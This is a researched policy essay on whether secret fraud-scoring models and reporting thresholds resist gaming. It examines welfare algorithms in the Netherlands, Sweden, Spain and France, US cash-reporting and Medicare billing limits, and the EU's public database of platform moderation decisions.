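Several European benefit agencies score claimants much as Italy scores small firms, but claimants usually see neither the formula nor the score. A high score can lead to a home visit or suspended payments. The usual defence of this secrecy is that disclosure would show cheats what to avoid. Courts, journalists and campaigners have tested that defence in the Netherlands, Sweden, Spain and France.

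### SyRI and the hidden indicators

The Dutch government used SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie, or System Risk Indication) to look for people likely to be committing benefit or tax fraud. ESCR-Net's *Nederlands Juristen Comité voor Mensenrechten et al. v. Netherlands* describes how a group of agencies chose a neighbourhood and pooled their data on its residents, which a model then compared with a set of risk indicators. The agencies could link up to 17 broad categories of previously separate data, according to OpenGlobalRights' *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states*. A private foundation replaced the names with codes and ran the model. The minister then reported the high-risk people to the agencies and entered their names in a register.

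The State withheld the model, the indicators and the exact data from the public and the judges. According to the Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), its reason was that people could adjust their conduct if they knew what the model looked for. This was a prediction, not evidence that anyone had done so.

The prediction that people would game published indicators could be right for some indicators and wrong for others. Suppose one indicator was a claim to live alone at an address that used as much water as a family of four. A couple hiding their relationship would find it hard to cut their water use for years. If the indicator was a second name on the broadband contract, they could quickly remove it. The judges couldn't see the indicators, so they couldn't tell which kind SyRI used.

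In February 2020 the court held that the SyRI law violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life. According to the legal blog Rechtenadvies (2020), the court reasoned that the law gave no insight into the indicators and the model, and lacked other safeguards that might have made up for this. The court did not hold that the State must always publish such a model, so it might have accepted a law that kept the indicators secret but let an independent body inspect them. Human Rights Watch (2020) reported that the court was not persuaded that the authorities had to hide how the model worked. Without that information, people under suspicion could hardly challenge an investigation. The government did not appeal, so the judgment is final, according to the campaign group Privacy First.

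### Rotterdam's retired model

Rotterdam had stopped using SyRI in 2019, but it also had its own model. From 2018 the city scored its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients using details such as their address, mental health history and hobbies. It investigated thousands of people with high scores and ended the benefits of hundreds, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm*, an account of its investigation with the Dutch broadcaster VPRO.

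Lighthouse Reports (2023) sent more than 100 freedom of information requests in a dozen countries, asking for the training data, the model file and the code of a welfare model. In The Markup's *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (2023), Lighthouse's reporters say it took nearly two years to get all three. The code shows how the city built the model, the training data shows what the model learned from, and the model file is the finished rule, which the reporters could run themselves.

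The journalists needed to run Rotterdam's model because it combined hundreds of decision trees, and nobody can tell who will score high by reading that many. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025) describe how the journalists tested the model on anonymised data about residents. With a working copy, a tester can also alter only one answer, such as gender, and see how much the score changes.

Lighthouse Reports and the magazine *WIRED* found that Rotterdam's welfare fraud model discriminated by ethnicity and gender. Women and people with weaker Dutch got higher risk scores, and *Rotterdam Risk Scores* points out that language skill can be a proxy for ethnicity. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Methodology*, the city told reporters it had never run code to check whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. The city could have run the journalists' test at any time, since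 it required no unusual techniques.

According to an article by *WIRED* and Lighthouse Reports, republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, Rotterdam paused the model in 2021 after external auditors found that some of the data risked biased results and that residents could not find out whether the model had flagged them. Disclosure did not prompt the pause, and the journalists only later showed how the model was biased.

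Accounts of the case describe no gaming after the release, and the city offered no evidence of any. But Rotterdam had retired the model by 2023, so its experience doesn't show that publishing a model in use is safe. The case suggests that retired models are still worth examining, although the people affected learn the results late. A woman whom the city investigated in 2018 had to wait five years to learn that her gender had counted against her.

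### Sweden's outcome data

In Sweden, journalists found similar problems without seeing any code. The Social Insurance Agency, Försäkringskassan, used a model to select claims for temporary parental allowance, which pays parents who stay home with a sick child. Lighthouse Reports asked about the agency's algorithms in October 2021, and the agency immediately refused. The reporters made dozens more requests over the next three years and went to court twice. The agency and other authorities refused nearly all of the requests.

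They got their data from the inspectorate that supervises the agency. The inspectorate released a dataset on 6,129 people whom the agency investigated in 2017, under freedom of information law, after the agency itself had refused to release it. Lighthouse Reports explains that the model had picked 5,082 of these people and the agency had picked the other 1,047 at random. The data showed whether investigators found a mistake in each group's claims.

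The random cases made a fair test possible, as they did in the American tax audits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that parents born abroad made 20% of the mistakes in the random sample but were 40% of the people the model picked. The model would then be picking them twice as often as their share of the mistakes would justify.

Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* published their results in November 2024. The model disproportionately flagged women, people born abroad, low earners and people without a degree. The data were seven years old by then, and the 1,047 random cases are not many once divided into groups. If a group makes up a fifth of the sample and a fifth of its members made mistakes, the margin of error on its rate is about five percentage points, which is small enough to detect a large disparity but not a small one.

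A table of outcomes by sex, country of birth and education would be of little use to a cheat, because it does not show which answers on a claim raise the score. The accounts of the refusals do not mention the agency giving any evidence of gaming. The inspectorate received a request for the same data and evidently saw no harm serious enough to justify withholding them.

The agency had used the system since at least 2013, according to National Technology News' *Amnesty urges Swedish authorities to stop use of discriminatory AI system*. People it wrongly flagged complained of delays and legal hurdles in getting their money, Amnesty International reported. Sweden's data protection authority began intervening in June 2025, and the agency then discontinued the model, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends 'discriminatory' AI model*. A few tables of results therefore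 had more effect than three years of requests for information about the algorithm.

### Spain's eligibility software

Spain's BOSCO program checks whether a household qualifies for the *bono social*, a discount on electricity bills for vulnerable consumers. It does not look for fraud. The law sets out the conditions for the discount, so the code should contain no secret threshold. An outsider who reads the code can check whether the program applies the law correctly.

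The journalism foundation Civio asked for the code in 2018. The government refused, citing intellectual property and security, and Civio lost several times in the lower courts. Civio's *Transparency of public-sector algorithms at stake* (2025) reports that the Supreme Court took the case in November 2024. In September 2025, the court ordered the government to hand over the code.

Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025) treats access to public information as a constitutional right that people can enforce against the administration. The transparency law limits that right, but an authority has to weigh those limits against the interest in disclosure. According to Civio (2025), neither national security nor intellectual property is an absolute bar. The judges accepted that publishing code can expose weaknesses, but reasoned that it also gives programmers a reason to take more care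 and lets independent experts find flaws early. The British guidance on algorithm records contains a similar argument.

The Spanish government's objection concerned attacks on the software rather than claimants who tailor their answers, and its case did not rest on evidence of gaming. An intruder who changed decisions or stole personal data would do real damage, but the ministry can repair a flaw in its code once somebody finds it. Repairing code would not help with a fraud rule that works only while people don't know it. Spain's transparency law also allows limits on disclosure to protect the prevention and investigation of offences, so a court could weigh a request for a fraud model differently. It would still need to weigh the particular harm, as the British tribunal required HMRC to do.

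### France publishes a model in use

France's family benefits agency, CNAF, has disclosed more than any of these authorities. Its local offices pay benefits to 13.8 million households a month, and a model scores each household's risk of having received too much. In January 2026 CNAF published the code of the model it had just started using.

CNAF, the French family benefits agency, had resisted disclosure for years. The digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net began investigating its risk-scoring system in 2022 and, after months of requests, obtained the code of two old versions, used from 2010 to 2014 and from 2014 to 2018. According to a parliamentary question by Catherine Couturier, each variable had a coefficient between −0.81 and +0.89, and the program added these up and converted the total into a risk score between 0 and 1. Being poor, unemployed or on minimum benefits raised the score,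 as did living in a deprived neighbourhood, according to La Quadrature du Net's *CAF*.

CNAF would not release the version then in use, which had been in service since late 2019. French law lets an authority withhold documents if their release would harm public security or the detection and prevention of offences. CNAF argued, in a passage quoted in a memo by the union CGT Finances, that fraudsters who knew the criteria could tailor false claims to them. According to the memo, the newer model was similar in principle to the old ones. If so, fraudsters had a rough guide to it from November 2023, when La Quadrature du Net published its analysis. CNAF later said it rebuilt the model in 2025 because of changes in the benefit rules and a new ethics policy, and did not mention gaming. This is weak evidence that publication did not lead to gaming, but CNAF offered even less evidence that it would.

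CNAF's new openness has been uneven. The agency posted the new code on 15 January 2026. Five days later, its brief to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, still defended keeping the code secret and did not mention the release, according to La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations* (2026). On 28 January, La Quadrature du Net asked for the model that CNAF had just retired, and it had received no answer when it wrote the *Mémoire*. The risk of gaming is a poor reason to withhold a model that no longer selects anyone, particularly when its successor is public.

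### What the French code reveals

The model looks for households that have been overpaid by at least €600 over at least six months. CNAF's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026) gives an odds ratio for each answer, the factor by which that answer multiplies the odds of such an overpayment. A household with a 10% risk has odds of 1 to 9. An odds ratio of 2.9 raises them to 2.9 to 9, or a risk of about 24%.

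CNAF now fills in most claimants' income from employers' data. The table gives some of the odds ratios for periods after that change and the most obvious way a cheat could avoid a high score.

| Feature of the household | Odds ratio | What a cheat would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits above €1,400 a month, compared with under €200 | 2.9 | Claim less money |
| At least two unchecked downward corrections of pre-filled income, by more than €150 a month on average | 2.9 | Keep the corrections to €150 |
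| In-work benefit above €250 a month, compared with none | 2.6 | Claim less money |
| A child over 19 at home | 2.1 | Leave the child off the claim |
| A partner without a job | 1.3 | Report a job, and its wages |
| Income of at least twice the minimum wage, compared with none | 0.4 | Report more income |

Most of these changes would cost the cheat money, because the model relies mainly on facts that also determine the benefit. The exception is the €150 threshold, since someone who understates their income by €140 a month avoids that feature. CNAF could have published the feature without the figure. On ethical grounds, CNAF also left out claimants' log-ins to its website and their contacts with staff, which would have been among the easiest features to manipulate.

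Publication has also changed the argument about discrimination, because CNAF and La Quadrature du Net can now argue about whether the law allows a particular weight instead of whether the weight exists. CNAF's *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l'algorithme d'appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026) explains that it excluded nationality, gender and address, but considered it unavoidable to use claimants' economic situation. CNAF accepts that the model selects more low-income households than wealthier ones, because benefits that depend on income are the most prone to error. La Quadrature du Net replies that a fact may be needed to calculate a benefit without being a fair reason to investigate someone.

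CNAF and La Quadrature du Net also disagree about how much the score matters. CNAF stresses that a member of staff decides whom to check. But La Quadrature du Net quotes minutes of CNAF's own ethics committee, which record that staff check almost all the files in the top 1% of scores, since their list is sorted by score. The code could not have revealed this, because it does not show what staff do with the results.

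La Quadrature du Net and its allies began their case in October 2024, and the French ombudsperson has since supported the claim of discrimination, according to La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026). The case was still pending in February 2026.

### Gangs and fraud that nobody sees

CNAF's old worry about organised fraud is more credible than its conduct in court might suggest. A gang with several hundred invented households can learn from each of them, unlike a parent with one claim, and it can use the published code to calculate every score before it files. Because it makes up all the answers, it can choose a family with no grown-up children and no corrections to its income. CNAF also keeps each model unchanged for several years, so a profile that works will keep working. Nobody records a successful scheme as fraud, so CNAF would see no known cases whether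 nobody gamed the model or a gang gamed it perfectly.

Even with the code, a gang has to accept less from each household or take a greater risk of being checked, because large payments raise the score. Most of the model's work also doesn't involve gangs. CNAF says the model's aim is to find mistakes, and only 7% of the checks it prompted in 2024 found fraud. Those checks still accounted for 26% of all the fraud detected. A separate national service for high-stakes fraud accounted for another 30%, and the January release does not cover how that service chooses its targets.

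Random checks can reveal some of the gaming that the model misses. CNAF checks 6,000 randomly chosen files a year, and it built the new model from two years of these files, 18% of which contained a large overpayment of the kind the model looks for. If many ordinary claimants learned to keep their scores down, overpayments would become more common among low-scoring files in the random sample. Random selection also limits what CNAF could lose to gaming. If gaming ruined the model, the agency could choose all its files at random and still find a large overpayment in nearly one in five, or somewhat fewer now that it fills in claimants' income for them.

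But if a gang invented 3,000 households among 13.8 million, the random sample would contain about one of them, and a caseworker might well take it for an isolated case. CNAF would be more likely to catch the gang by looking for links between files, such as a shared bank account. It has more reason to keep these checks secret than any others.

It is too early to say whether publication has led to gaming. CNAF detected €508.8 million of fraud in 2025, up from €449.2 million (CNAF, 2026), but this was before it released the code. Comparing overpayments before and after the release will be difficult because pre-filled income is reducing errors at the same time. The €150 threshold allows a cleaner test. CNAF records every correction claimants make to their income, so it can check whether corrections began to cluster just below €150 after January 2026. It could publish counts of these corrections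 without identifying anyone.

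## Cash reports and Medicare claims: thresholds made public and thresholds withheld

American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, a threshold that anyone who handles a lot of cash soon learns. They also file reports on customers who seem to be avoiding that threshold, and are not allowed to tell those customers. Medicare, the public health insurance that mainly covers older Americans, similarly publishes most of its automatic limits on what a doctor can bill for one patient in a day but keeps the rest confidential.

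### The $10,000 threshold

A bank, casino or money-transfer shop that handles more than $10,000 in cash for a customer in one day sends a report to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau. The report includes the customer's name, address and taxpayer number, and law enforcement agencies can search it. The report is not an accusation of a crime, and the transaction goes ahead. The Treasury set the $10,000 threshold in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation. With that adjustment, it would have been about $72,900 in 2023, according to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), a study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO).

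Someone with $40,000 of drug money could avoid a report by depositing $8,000 on each of five days. Officials call this structuring, and FinCEN's *Suspicious Activity Reporting Structuring* gives the example of repeated deposits of $9,900. Since 1987 banks have had to add up the related transactions they know about in a single day, but this does not catch deposits spread over a week.

According to Lincoln Daily News, Congress made structuring, or splitting deposits to avoid a report, a crime in the 1980s because traffickers in Miami were sending many couriers from bank to bank with small deposits. Offenders face up to five years in prison and can lose the money. The federal definition, quoted in Wolters Kluwer's *"Structuring" and your obligations with respect to structuring*, covers people who never exceed $10,000 at any one bank on any one day. Because the offense depends on the purpose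 of the splitting, it applies even to honestly earned money, according to an IRS passage in WTOP's *If You Deposit a Lot of Cash Does Your Bank Report It* (2021).

This crime depends on a public threshold because people must know about a rule to avoid it deliberately. Federal investigators told GAO that raising the threshold could make it harder to prove that a suspect knew about it.

The penalty can also apply to people who only want privacy. Bank staff told GAO that some customers who are uncomfortable giving personal details cancel a large transaction or break it up. A shopkeeper who splits a deposit for this reason may be committing a crime even if the money is from ordinary sales, and the bank has to report her.

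### Reports that the customer never sees

In 1992 Congress authorised the Treasury to require reports of suspicious activity, including suspected structuring. Federal law forbids a bank to tell the customer that it has filed one. A launderer who deposits $9,000, then $8,000, then $7,000 sees the bank accept all three and doesn't learn which looked suspicious. He can't work out the threshold from outcomes, as a gang could with test claims, because the bank hides the outcome as well as the rule. If the bank later closes his account, he may guess why, but he still won't know which deposit raised suspicion.

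An honest customer doesn't know about a report either, so she cannot correct a mistaken one. She has to rely on the bank, its regulators or an investigator to notice the mistake.

FinCEN publishes the warning signs it wants banks to look for. In October 2026 it issued an alert about certain cross-border payments and a notice about criminals exploiting charities, according to Newsroom America's *FinCEN Issues Alert and Notice to Support New Fraud Prevention Measures* (2026). Staff at thousands of institutions need such guidance, so FinCEN would struggle to keep it from criminals for long. A general warning is also hard to exploit. If banks look for deposits too large for the customer's business, a launderer who owns a nail salon has to keep his deposits plausible for a salon, which limits how much he can launder.

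A bank's own alert settings are review triggers with exact figures. Suppose a bank's software flags three cash deposits of between $7,000 and $10,000 within ten days. A launderer who knew this could avoid the alert with little inconvenience by depositing $6,900 each time. An honest customer has no use for the figures, so secrecy is easier to justify for the settings than for the warning signs. Secrecy can fail, since bank employees have sometimes helped launderers, but a bank can change a setting that leaks, and other banks may use different ones.

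### How common splitting is

Banks and other institutions reported more than 900,000 suspected structuring activities in each year from 2019 to 2023, according to GAO. Some of these reports must concern people like the shopkeeper. The Justice Department prosecuted only 787 structuring cases between 2009 and 2014, according to Lincoln Daily News. The years differ, but prosecutors evidently pursue very few of the people banks suspect.

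Counts of suspicions also miss any splitting that the banks don't notice. Nershi (2024), in *How Strong are AML Regulations in Practice*, looked for it in transactions from over 60 cryptocurrency exchanges. Customers face extra checks when they convert cryptocurrency worth more than 1,000 dollars or euros into ordinary money, and Nershi found significant bunching at that threshold. This is good evidence that people respond to a public threshold, but it doesn't distinguish criminals from customers who dislike handing over documents.

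*What Happens When You Can No Longer Commingle Your Dirty Cash* (2024) examines ten years of suspicious activity reports and finds that reports of structuring rose by a statistically significant amount when many cash-heavy businesses closed in the spring of 2020. The study's explanation is that criminals had been mixing illegal cash with the takings of these businesses and, once they closed, had to split their deposits because they no longer had a plausible reason for large ones. If so, the $10,000 report had been a weak obstacle to anyone with a busy shop, who could let the bank file it and give a good explanation for the deposit. But the pandemic also changed how honest people used cash, which could account for some of the rise.

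### Whether the reports are useful

Financial institutions filed about 167 million cash reports from 2014 to 2023, and law enforcement agencies opened about 5.4% of them through FinCEN's portal. Some agencies also search copies on their own systems, so the true share is probably higher. In GAO's survey, an estimated 91% of agencies considered the reports important to their investigations or prosecutions. But an estimated 90% could have used suspicious activity reports instead, and 64% could have done so about as efficiently.

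Few agencies track what the reports achieve. The IRS's criminal investigators do, and they started about 35 cases a year from cash reports between 2020 and 2022. In the 2025 fiscal year, nearly 67% of their investigations had a main subject who appeared in a cash report, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Bank Secrecy Act Filings Used in Almost All IRS-CI Investigations*. That is weak evidence that the reports help investigators, because anyone running a cash business is likely to appear in one.

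Many of the officials GAO interviewed defended the threshold differently. They said that criminals know about it, and that avoiding it forces them into behaviour that is easier to detect. A single deposit of $40,000 from a car dealer may look normal, but five deposits of $8,000 look odd. On this view, the authorities want criminals to react to the rule because the reaction is more informative than the report would have been. The argument is plausible, and it would explain how a threshold could be worth having even if nobody opened most of the reports. GAO did not test it, and doing so would require knowing how many launderers banks catch this way and how many avoid the threshold in less noticeable ways.

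### A lower threshold near the Mexican border

In March 2025 FinCEN ordered money services businesses (such as cheque cashers and money-transfer shops) in 30 ZIP codes in Texas and California to report cash transactions above $200. It had some reason to concentrate on these businesses, because agencies had opened nearly 10% of the recent cash reports from such businesses in a single year, compared with under 3% of those from banks.

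Local orders of this kind are confidential by law unless the Treasury decides otherwise. The Treasury explained in 1989 that if criminals learned where the extra reporting applied, they would move to a branch it did not cover. FinCEN still published the 2025 order. It applied to an area with more than a million people and required shops to ask customers for identity details, so it probably would not have stayed secret for long.

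Customers did start to move, according to the federal appeals ruling in *Novedades y Servicios, Inc. v. FinCEN* (Ninth Circuit, 2026). Novedades, a small San Diego shop, had never handled a cash transaction above $10,000, but the order covered at least 99% of its business. In the one week the order applied to the shop, it lost 50% to 60% of the customers to whom its owner explained the rule. Some told her they would go to shops in other ZIP codes, and one competitor outside the area was a five-minute drive away.

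These figures come from a business that was suing the government, although other businesses in San Diego and Texas reported similar losses. The figures also don't show how drug traffickers responded, which remains unknown, because the customers were mostly cashing pay cheques or sending money. Many of these customers feared that giving their details would put them on a list of criminals.

The court voted two to one to uphold an injunction against enforcing the order in southern California. It held that FinCEN had probably broken the law by skipping public consultation and ignoring the cost of compliance. The government's appeal in a similar Texas case was still pending in September 2026, according to *9th Circuit upholds injunction against cash transaction reporting order* (Papers, Please!, 2026).

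FinCEN has meanwhile kept reissuing the order. It raised the threshold to $1,000 and, in March 2026, extended the area to whole counties in Arizona, Texas and New Mexico. The current version, FinCEN's *Geographic Targeting Order Imposing Recordkeeping and Reporting Requirements* (2026), covers ZIP codes in Texas and New Mexico until 1 March 2027. It also encourages businesses to report customers who try to evade the $1,000 threshold.

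When FinCEN announced this version, it predicted new leads for investigators but gave no results from the earlier ones. The order will not produce the data for a proper test, because it requires no reports on transactions below $1,000 or in neighbouring ZIP codes, where avoidance would show up. FinCEN gave the court an internal memorandum about the original order, but with the whole "Analytic Plan" section blacked out. Hiding the analysis from traffickers makes sense, but it leaves the public unable to judge whether the reports are worth the cost to shops like Novedades.

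### Medicare's limits

A Medically Unlikely Edit is an automatic limit on the units of a service that a provider can bill for one patient on one day. For example, a doctor can bill for at most five soft-tissue biopsies of the forearm or wrist. If a line on the claim exceeds the limit, the system denies the whole line. Providers who need to bill for more can add a code, called a modifier, to explain why.

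The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, introduced the limits in January 2007 and at first kept all of them confidential. CMS refused doctors' requests for the list because some providers could use it to bill for the maximum, according to AAPC's *Compliance Watch Those Big Ticket Claims*. In October 2008, CMS published most of the limits of one to three units. In a letter announcing the change, CMS (2008) said it would not publish all the limits of four or more, because of concerns about fraud and abuse.

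It makes sense to publish low limits and withhold high ones. If the limit for an operation is one, a surgeon who has done one can't add another to the claim. But suppose the limit for a drug is 40 units and a typical patient needs 12. A dishonest clinic that knows the limit can bill for 40 every time, while one that doesn't know it risks going over and losing payment for the whole claim line.

By January 2013 CMS had published 20,750 limits and withheld another 4,150, one in six of the total. According to GAO's *Medicare Program Integrity* (2013), the withheld limits were for items that providers had billed fraudulently or abusively in the past, including some drugs and medical equipment. CMS still publishes most limits and withholds the rest, and it can change whether a limit is published, according to its *Medicare NCCI Medically Unlikely Edits (MUEs)*.

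Hiding a limit makes it harder to correct. CMS sends proposed limits to medical societies for comment, but not the ones it intends to hide, so specialists cannot point out that some patients need more than the limit allows. CMS officials also acknowledged to GAO that honest providers may fail to add a modifier because they do not know a limit exists.

### What a denied claim reveals

Medicare cannot hide its decisions as banks do, because a provider has to know whether it will be paid. The denial carries its own code, 151, according to CGS Medicare's *Medically Unlikely Edits (MUEs) & Clinically Unbelievable Edits (CUEs)* (2021). If Medicare pays a clinic for 36 units of the drug and then refuses a claim line for 44 under this code, the limit is between 36 and 43. A billing company with many clients could narrow the range without submitting a false claim. CMS updates the limits every quarter,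 but what the company has learned goes out of date only for the limits that change.

For several years, a provider could exceed a limit without knowing what it was, because the system checked each line of a claim separately. Two lines of 30 units would pass a limit of 40, much like a deposit split to stay under the reporting threshold. GAO found that in 2011 Medicare paid about $14 million above hidden limits for claims with no modifier to explain the excess, out of $23.9 billion for the services concerned. In April 2013, CMS began adding up the day's units for some services, much as banks had been doing with cash since 1987.

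An earlier GAO study had found $8.6 million of payments above the published limits in the 2010 fiscal year. The two figures do not show whether secrecy works, because they cover different services and count billing above the limit. The danger of publishing a limit is that providers will bill up to it, which neither figure measures. The HHS inspector general's audit, *Medicare Part B Overpaid Millions for Selected Outpatient Drugs*, doesn't measure this either. It found $35.8 million of overpayments over three years, mostly involving the wrong number of units. Many of the drugs had no limit, and even a public one would have stopped the largest of those errors.

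CMS could test its reason for secrecy with data it already holds. Whenever it publishes a previously confidential limit, it could check whether more claims arrive at exactly that number, compared with services whose limits stayed confidential. The 2008 release would be a poor test because limits of one to three leave little room for padding.

### Hidden checks behind a public rule

The public threshold is only one part of each system. Splitting deposits to avoid a report is a crime, and so is knowingly billing Medicare for treatment that nobody received, even if the number of units is within the limit. The hidden checks give investigators a chance to notice either crime. Palmetto GBA, a company that processes Medicare claims, warns providers in its *Medically Unlikely Edits (MUEs) Reminder* that claims within a limit can still face further medical review. Before Medicare pays, CMS's Fraud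 Prevention System also compares claims with patterns such as the provider's past billing. A clinic that bills for 40 units every time could stand out in that comparison, and it does not know how much padding would be safe.

This arrangement suits rules whose evasion shows up in the records, as repeated deposits of $9,900 and repeated claims at the maximum do. A customer who drives five minutes to a shop outside the reporting area creates no unusual record, which is one reason a public threshold works less well when it applies only to certain ZIP codes.

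It also needs somebody to carry out the hidden checks. In 2013 GAO gave Medicare's contractors lists of ten providers in their areas that had received at least $3,000 above the hidden limits. Only one of the listed providers was already under review, because of a fraud referral that did not specifically concern those limits. The cases were not hard to find, since 100 providers had received nearly 44% of the excess payments. According to GAO, CMS was reviewing all the limits every quarter by 2016, and in 2017 it showed GAO a new report for monitoring them. Doctors and patients could not have discovered the earlier neglect, because they could see neither the limits nor the reviews. CMS could publish how many providers it reviews for suspicious billing, and how much money it recovers, without revealing what triggers a review.

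## The European Union's public database of moderation decisions

The European Union publishes billions of individual decision records. Social networks, marketplaces, app stores and other online platforms have to file one almost every time they remove a post, hide a product or suspend an account. Each record names the platform and gives a reason, but a reader usually cannot tell what the post contained or who wrote it.

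The duty comes from the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms. Article 17, reproduced in Prighter's *Statement of reasons*, applies to any service that hosts users' content. If the service removes or demotes something a user posted, stops their payments or suspends their account, it must send them a "clear and specific" statement of reasons. The statement must cover what the service did, the facts and the law or contract term it relied on, whether software was involved, and how to appeal.

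Online platforms must also send these statements, without personal data, to the European Commission's public database (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024, *Automated Transparency*). The largest platforms began filing in September 2023 and the rest in February 2024, though small firms are exempt.

In September 2026 the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* page reported 3.8 billion statements for the previous 180 days, or about 21 million a day. They came from 367 platforms, which had marked 43% of the decisions as fully automated. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) reports that by 16 November the database's search page, which keeps statements for six months, listed 4.7 billion.

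### One record, field by field

Suppose a video platform uses a model to detect adverts for unlicensed medicines. The model scores each video from 0 to 1, and the platform automatically removes any that score 0.90 or more. A user uploads an advert for slimming pills, and it scores 0.94. The table compares what the platform knows about this case with what it would file in the database under the fields set out in the European Commission's *API and Schema*.

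| What the platform knows | What goes into the database |
|---|---|
| The video | Only the type of content, "video" |
| The user's name and account | Nothing, except optionally whether the account is business or private |
| The score, 0.94 | No field |
| The threshold, 0.90 | No field |
| Uploaded at 09:12 on 3 March, removed at 09:13 | The two dates, without times |
| The model found the video and no human looked at it | Own initiative; automated detection "yes"; decision "fully automated" |
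| It removed the video throughout the EU | "Removal of content" and a list of countries |
| The video broke its rule on medicines | "Incompatible with terms and conditions", a category from a fixed list, and an explanation of up to 2,000 characters |
| Other facts behind the decision | Up to 5,000 characters of free text |
| How the user can appeal | No field |

The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the database leaves out appeal routes because they matter only to the user. The FAQ also directs researchers who want to see the content to a separate procedure for requesting platforms' data. The only identifier a platform can file for the content itself is a product's barcode number. This exception is sensible because other marketplaces may sell the same dangerous toy and can use the number to find it.

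The log of repair claims in the earlier example revealed the threshold because it listed the amount of every claim, whether or not a caseworker had reviewed it. The EU database contains no scores or videos, and platforms file nothing about the videos they leave up. A million records like the one in the table would therefore reveal no more about the 0.90 threshold than a single record does, unless the platform mentioned it in the free text.

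The pill seller can still upload slightly different videos and see which ones the platform leaves up. The database does not help him do this, and closing it would not stop him.

### The exemption for spam

Platforms do not have to give a statement of reasons when they act against "deceptive high-volume commercial content", which in practice means spam. Recital 55 of the Act, in the text from the Council of the EU, gives bots and fake accounts as examples of how people spread it. The recital does not explain the exemption, but without one, a spammer with ten thousand accounts could compare ten thousand explanations to work out what triggers the filter. Spammers can still check whether their adverts are visible, so the exemption hides only the reason for a decision.

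The platform itself decides what counts as spam. If it mistakes a small trader's adverts for spam, she gets no explanation and nothing is recorded in the public database, so outsiders cannot count such mistakes. The recital preserves her right to go to court, but she would have to start without knowing what she had supposedly done. The exemption also covers only commercial content, so the operators of a network of fake accounts promoting a political candidate would seem to be entitled to reasons, although they could learn from them just as spammers could.

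### Checking the database against the platforms' own reports

Platforms write their own records, so researchers have tried to check their accuracy. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2025), in *The DSA Transparency Database*, examined 353 million statements from the first 100 days and found many inconsistencies, with the most at X (formerly Twitter). In July 2025 the Commission standardised the separate moderation reports that platforms must publish, and adjusted the database to match.

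In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) compared all 630 million statements that eight social media platforms filed in the second half of 2025 with the totals in the same platforms' reports. The table covers restrictions the platforms imposed on their own initiative for breaches of their terms, and its two columns should be equal.

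| Platform | Database (millions) | Platform's own report (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 | 171.8 |
| Instagram | 53.1 | 55.9 |
| Pinterest | 168.6 | 184.3 |
| TikTok | 169.2 | 258.7 |
| YouTube, without adverts | 0.17 | 29.95 |
| Snapchat | 0.69 | 19.8 |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 | 4.0 |
| X | None | 20.9 |

The spam exemption might explain part of the gap at YouTube, Snapchat and LinkedIn, if their reports count spam removals that the database leaves out. But it cannot explain why Snapchat filed 1,755,538 statements in the database for restrictions that followed a notice of illegal content, yet reported only 2,961 such actions.

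The labels for automation are no more reliable. X marked nearly all of its statements as "not automated", yet it also reported restricting nearly all of the content on the day it was posted, a combination that Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible. Meta's Facebook and Instagram classed no decisions as fully automated, although their reports describe extensive automated moderation. Pinterest labelled 99% of its decisions "partially automated" in the database but reported very high levels of full automation elsewhere.

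Some of this may be honest confusion, because the Commission has not clearly defined where partial automation ends. The 43% on the Commission's page therefore partly reflects how 367 platforms interpret the term. Most of the statements may not come from social media. Of the 131 million statements from November 2023 that Kaushal and colleagues studied, 52% came from Google Shopping.

Platforms must file their decisions "without undue delay". LinkedIn and Snapchat generally filed on the day of the decision, but the median delay was 17.6 days at TikTok and 30.9 days at X. X filed almost nothing in the first 56 days of the period, and TikTok filed nothing on 36 separate days. A journalist using the database to follow moderation during an election campaign could easily have to wait until after the vote for the records.

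X, which also publishes its ranking code and the data behind its Community Notes, had the worst database records of the eight but one of the best periodic reports. Trujillo and colleagues suspect that separate teams produce the two. The records could be compared with the reports only because the law requires both. A reader with the database alone could not have noticed that 20.9 million restrictions were missing from it.

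These findings all concern the quality of the records. The researchers could see that X's labels were implausible, but they did not have the posts, so they could not judge whether X or any other platform had been right to remove a particular post.

### What the coarse fields hide

Kaushal and colleagues found that 99.8% of the statements in their sample cited the platform's own terms rather than a law. A reader who wants to know which rule a user broke therefore depends heavily on the category, and the categories overlap. The most common category on the Commission's page is a catch-all, "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions". Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026) point out in *Towards More Granular Reasoning* that it has its own keywords for nudity, age restrictions and banned goods, which more specific categories also cover. Every breach of a specific rule is also a breach of the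 terms, so a platform can truthfully choose either label.

The platform in the invented case could file the pill advert under unsafe products, scams, consumer information or the catch-all category. Someone studying how platforms treat illegal medicines would have to search all four and still not know how many adverts they had missed.

Ranucci and colleagues also used a language model to match the categories to the written rules of 31 services. The model's matches agreed poorly with the judgments of the one person who checked a sample, so the study's counts of overlaps are rough. The duplication in the Commission's list is better evidence, since anyone can check it by reading the list.

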